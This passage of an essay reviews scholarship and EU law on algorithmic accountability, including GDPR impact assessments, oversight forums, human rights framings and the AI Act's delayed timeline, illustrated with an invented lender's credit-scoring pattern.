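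According to Wachter, a good criterion is stable, transparent, empirically coherent, and ethically and normatively acceptable. The lender's pattern does badly because it may change whenever the lender updates its model, the applicants don't know about it, and nobody can say why it should predict default. Missed payments do much better by every one of these standards. Publishing the pattern would not satisfy Wachter, who holds that people need control over the criteria, which information alone will not give them.

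Wachter considers these criteria "effectively impossible to meet in practice" for AI, so using them as a test would rule out the fair differentiation that Vedder and Naudts expect as well as the unfair kind. The requirement that a criterion be ethically acceptable also restates the question the test is meant to answer. And control is not always necessary for fairness, as the school lottery shows.

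Naudts and Vedder (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, begin with the idea that a procedure is unfair when it is arbitrary. They take three senses of "arbitrary" from the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman: unpredictable, unconstrained by rules laid down in advance, and irrational. The lender could avoid all three by announcing the pattern, applying it to every applicant, and showing that refusing the group saves €34,000. Naudts and Vedder acknowledge that AI may satisfy the demand for rationality too easily, since finding relevant distinctions is often the whole purpose of the analysis.

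They therefore suggest also considering the disadvantage a system is likely to cause. They draw on John Rawls's difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities are justified only if they benefit the least advantaged. Applying it to the lender would require facts beyond the default rate, such as how poor the 1,000 are and whether refusing them makes loans cheaper for people who are poorer still. They also draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who looks at how institutions treat people. On this view, a system can wrong people by misrepresenting or deindividualizing them, regardless of what they lose materially. Vedder had already raised this worry in the 1990s. Naudts and Vedder use the example of a credit score based on keystrokes to ask whether scrutiny should extend beyond socially recognisable groups. But they say at the outset that they do not aim to promote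 a decisive view of fairness, and they don't say which of these approaches should take priority when they conflict.

None of these works supplies the test that the 2017 article lacks. For Naudts, at least, this is partly deliberate. In *Algorithmic Governance*, he doubts that policymakers should settle on a single criterion while the long-term effects of automated decisions are unknown, and prefers a flexible concept that they re-evaluate from time to time. He admits that a single criterion would stop companies from choosing whichever ethics suit them. His caution makes sense for legislation, which has to cover many uses of algorithms. It is harder to defend to the 920 applicants, because the outcome of their complaint would depend on the idea of fairness held by whoever heard it.

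## Who should receive the account, and when

The 1,000 refused applicants cannot question the lender's pattern because they do not know it exists. Somebody else has to ask about it, and under the GDPR the lender itself should be the first to do so.

### Assessment before use

Article 24 of the GDPR requires a controller to adopt measures to ensure, and be able to prove, that it complies with the regulation. The measures must fit the type of processing and the risks to people. Article 30 requires the controller to keep a record of its purposes, the categories of people and data involved and the recipients of the data, among other things. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. One case it lists is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people as a basis for decisions that significantly affect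 them, which describes most credit scoring.

In the assessment, the controller describes the processing and its purposes, considers whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and what it will do about them. If a high risk would remain, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. According to Vedder and Naudts, these duties make the controller examine its own plans and give the authority something to check. The European Commission had also expected them to make later supervision cheaper.

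Vedder and Naudts's doubts suggest that supervision after the fact cannot shrink by much. The invented lender could state in advance that it will use browser settings, typing rhythm and time spent on the form to predict defaults, but not that the algorithm would single out 1,000 people with an 8% default rate, because nobody knows that until the algorithm has run. If the lender then noticed that typing rhythm also predicts who will accept a higher interest rate, it would have a new purpose that its assessment never considered. Vedder and Naudts conclude that controllers must also give accounts afterwards. They add that the GDPR names discrimination as a risk to assess, but that many algorithms are meant to sort people, and an assessor cannot always tell which sorting is unfair.

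Article 35(11) of the GDPR, which Vedder and Naudts do not discuss, applies after processing has started. It requires the controller to review, where necessary and at least when the risk changes, whether it is keeping to its assessment. Article 35(9) also requires it to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". But the controller makes the initial judgment about whether the risk has changed and whether consultation is appropriate, and the GDPR does not oblige it to publish the result. A lender that never notices the 1,000, for example, would see no reason for a review.

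### Accounts after the fact

Later researchers have taken up the question of timing, and some cite the 2017 article. The fullest treatment is Maranke Wieringa's *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020), a systematic review of research on algorithmic accountability. Wieringa, then at Utrecht University, began with 27 articles she already considered relevant, including Vedder and Naudts's. She searched databases for the keywords that most often occurred together in these articles, refined the search using the results, and ended with 242 articles from 2008 to 2018. She selected 93 as core articles and analysed 61.

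Wieringa cites Vedder and Naudts both among the scholars who recommend impact assessments and among those who point out that nobody can foresee everything a system will do. She also cites them for the view that only accounts given after the fact are meaningful, because Big Data research keeps looking for new uses of the same data. That overstates their view, since they only call later accounts important and also recommend impact assessments as a first step.

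Wieringa wants accounts throughout a system's life, from the decision to build it to its maintenance and retirement. One of her examples shows why even a perfectly predictable system should be reviewed again once it is in use. Rotterdam used a simple program to check whether people kept to their repayment arrangements, and it automatically ended an arrangement if an instalment was one cent off. After the 2018 municipal election, a coalition that included left-leaning parties replaced a centre-right one. An assessment before use could have described the one-cent rule exactly, but the new coalition might not have wanted that rule. Wieringa warns that software can lock in the values of the people who commissioned it long after they have left office.

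A later account depends on records of what the system did and why people built it that way. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines how keeping such records affects organisations. It starts from the idea of capture that Philip Agre developed in the 1990s. Agre observed that before computers can track work, somebody has to divide it into units a computer can register, and workers then adjust to the tracking. Chappidi and colleagues argue that the same happens when an organisation records its work to account for it. They use "accountability capture" to mean both this reorganisation and its side effects.

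To look for such effects, they recruited 400 professionals with software experience through the online platform Prolific and surveyed 100 who said they worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries. Of the 100, 87% said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47% said it also kept records by hand. A majority (58%) agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of those thought the change was for the better. Some said colleagues had become more careful about documentation.

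But 23 respondents said that employees had resisted or evaded the record-keeping. One reported that people had altered information en masse to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The survey cannot show how common this is, since it relies on online panel members' reports about their own workplaces, and most of them had no more than five years' experience. Still, the example exposes a weakness in accounts given after the fact, because an auditor may receive complete and tidy records that employees prepared for the audit.

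Most of these records also seem to stay inside the organisation. The most common reason for keeping them, which 74% gave, was to monitor or improve the system's performance. Only 11% said an outside organisation had queried or challenged their records. Better records would do little to help the refused applicants unless someone outside the organisation had the power and the interest to read them.

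### The limits of a single forum

Under the GDPR, the account goes mainly to the data subject. Vedder and Naudts find this appealing in principle but unsuitable for decisions that affect large groups, random groups or people whose data nobody has collected. They therefore turn to public bodies as recipients.

National data protection authorities are the obvious candidates, since they can demand a controller's records and controllers must tell them about high risks that remain after an assessment. Vedder and Naudts mention the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, who thought these authorities could play a key role, but they ask whether the authorities can master the complexity of the algorithms and do justice to every interest involved. They call the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the heads of the national authorities, another possible forum because it can issue guidelines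 on decisions based on profiling. This power alone hardly makes it one, since the board can write guidelines without hearing any individual controller explain itself.

Vedder and Naudts worry mainly that a single authority represents particular interests and may miss others. They give the example of a credit score, which can affect a person's other opportunities. Suppose a landlord also uses the lender's score to choose tenants. A data protection authority can ask whether the lender and the landlord each handled the score lawfully. But it has no particular responsibility for housing, and may not ask whether people with little credit history can still find somewhere to live.

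In response, Vedder and Naudts propose a wide exchange of knowledge among technical experts, ethicists, non-governmental organisations, companies and others with a stake in the outcome. They also want someone to monitor industries that rely heavily on algorithms, so that threats to social values come to light in time. Once monitoring shows where the risks are concrete, lawmakers could set up authorities for those contexts, much as discrimination law singles out employment and education. Codes of conduct, which the GDPR encourages associations of controllers to write, could serve as building blocks, although Vedder and Naudts say that a code is not accountability.

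They also see obstacles, since competition law may limit what rival companies can share and organisations with conflicting interests may refuse to take part. The GDPR's preamble says that associations should consult stakeholders when they draw up a code, but its binding articles do not mention this. Vedder and Naudts also report a more centralised proposal by the French writer Pierre Bellanger for a single data agency that would have to authorise any collection or processing of personal data. They call the proposal far-reaching and do not adopt it.

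Context-specific authorities could bring back the problem they are meant to solve. A credit authority would understand lending better than a data protection authority does, but would have even less reason to look at flats. The proposal works only if the authorities share their findings or the broader monitoring continues alongside them. Vedder and Naudts do not say who would do the monitoring, what powers it would involve or whether the new authorities could impose fines.

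Wieringa found that many authors, including Vedder and Naudts, think adequate oversight bodies are missing and call for new ones, but that the precise form of these bodies is largely undeveloped in the literature.

### Many actors and many forums

Vedder and Naudts write as though the account had one right recipient, who is hard to identify. Wieringa instead defines algorithmic accountability as a "networked account", in which several actors answer to several forums at different stages of a system's life. A forum may receive an account of the whole system or only of the part that concerns it. As in Bovens's definition, the actors may face consequences.

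This approach works for a bank that licenses its scoring system from a vendor. The vendor chose the training data and could explain that choice to an auditor. The bank's managers chose to buy the system and set the minimum score for a loan, and they could justify those decisions to a financial regulator. An applicant needs to hear only about her own refusal. In the 2017 article, the bank is responsible for all of these explanations.

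Wieringa describes a Dutch case that involved several forums. Municipalities and other public bodies used a system called SyRI to identify people likely to commit benefit fraud, based on data ranging from water use to permit applications. The responsible minister had to answer to the House of Representatives. A group of civil society organisations obtained some information through freedom of information requests and sued the state. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The organisations could sue without first finding a benefit claimant who knew how the system had assessed her.

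More forums also mean more work and more room for confusion. In her review, Wieringa lists the "problem of many eyes" among the risks to accountability. The bank's auditor, its regulator and a court may apply different standards, and each may assume that another has examined the training data. Wieringa proposes specifying what each actor owes each forum, but she does not say in her definition who should specify it. Vedder and Naudts at least start with an identifiable party, the controller, whom an authority can call first.

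### Human rights law as the framework

McGregor, Murray and Ng (2019) argue in *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability* that much of the missing framework already exists. They object that researchers often describe harm in vague terms such as "unfairness" or "bias". Human rights law offers an agreed list of rights and established tests for violations of them. It obliges states to prevent violations, monitor risks, provide remedies and protect people from harm by companies.

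McGregor and colleagues, like Wieringa, want assessments both during design and after a system is in use. They want these assessments to consider every human right, not only privacy and discrimination. In their view, the developer should assess foreseeable uses and state the conditions under which the system works properly. A buyer who changes those conditions has to make a new assessment and answer for the consequences.

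Vedder and Naudts see the unpredictability of an algorithm's results as a reason to demand an account later. McGregor and colleagues argue instead that an organisation should bear more responsibility if it knowingly uses a system whose effects it cannot predict. In some cases, they say, it should not use the system. They hold that an algorithm may never decide alone on a prison sentence, bail or parole, because detention requires reasons specific to the individual and a prediction based on similar people does not supply them.

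They are more specific about oversight than Vedder and Naudts. For public decisions, they suggest an independent body established by legislation, with enough money and technical expertise, possibly modelled on the bodies that supervise state surveillance. They judged that the UK's new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did not qualify because it could only advise. They also suggest letting people bring claims when they suspect, but cannot prove, that an algorithm has harmed them.

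This proposal would help a prisoner more than the refused borrowers. As McGregor and colleagues acknowledge, international law places direct obligations on states but only "expectations" on companies. A private lender's refusal of a small consumer loan might not interfere with any human right, and the 1,000 borrowers would still have to show that their treatment was discriminatory. Vedder and Naudts deliberately made their term "unfair differentiation" broad, but it is the kind of vague term that McGregor and colleagues criticise.

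### What the AI Act provides

The AI Act contains counterparts to several of the 2017 proposals. This does not show that the article influenced the Act, since impact assessments, financial supervisors and codes of conduct existed well before 2017.

Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. In the 2024 text, the duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that ranks job applicants does not have to make this assessment. A lender would have to describe how it will use the system, which people and groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they risk, how humans will oversee the system, and what the lender will do if the harm occurs. It would also have to update the assessment when these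 facts change and notify a market surveillance authority of the results.

This comes close to the broader assessment that Vedder and Naudts wanted, because it extends beyond data protection and mentions groups. But a lender has to consider only its own use of the system, not the landlord's use of the score. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations in the assessment, but Article 27 does not require it. Vedder and Naudts regretted the same feature in the GDPR.

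For accounts after the fact, the Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or market them under their own name, to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Because each provider monitors its own product, this is narrower than the industry-wide monitoring that Vedder and Naudts proposed. An authority would learn of the refusal of the 1,000 this way only if the provider or the lender recognised it as a breach.

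The Act most closely resembles the paper's proposals in its choice of authorities. The national financial supervisor normally oversees high-risk systems that banks use for financial services. A data protection authority or a similarly independent body oversees several uses in policing and migration. The 2024 text also lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation they need for their work, and request tests of a system if the documents are not enough. An equality body could therefore examine a credit system that a financial supervisor had approved, which partly answers the objection that an authority with one task will miss other interests. An advisory forum with members from industry, civil society and universities provides a modest version of the stakeholder exchange, and the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems that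 are not high-risk.

Much of this does not apply yet. A separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Digital Omnibus that would change the GDPR is still a proposal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

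| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on governance, penalties and general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus, including on "nudification" apps |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act |
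| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, counts credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses. Annex III lists these uses, so lenders do not have to make an Article 27 fundamental rights assessment until December 2027. In practice, monitoring of such systems after release is also delayed, because that duty applies only to high-risk systems. The authorities have had a legal basis since 2025, but they have no such assessments of credit scoring to receive yet.

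The delay came about partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus merely bought time. She objects to the Act because she thinks it demands too much of high-risk systems, so she is unlikely to welcome the duties that resemble Vedder and Naudts's proposals, whenever they start.

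Until then, the invented lender still has to carry out the impact assessment and keep the records that the GDPR requires, and consult the data protection authority about any remaining high risk. The wait may also extend past the new dates. The 2024 text exempted private firms' systems that were already on the market when the high-risk rules were due to start, unless their design later changed significantly. On those terms, a lender with an established scoring system could avoid Article 27 until it significantly changed the design.
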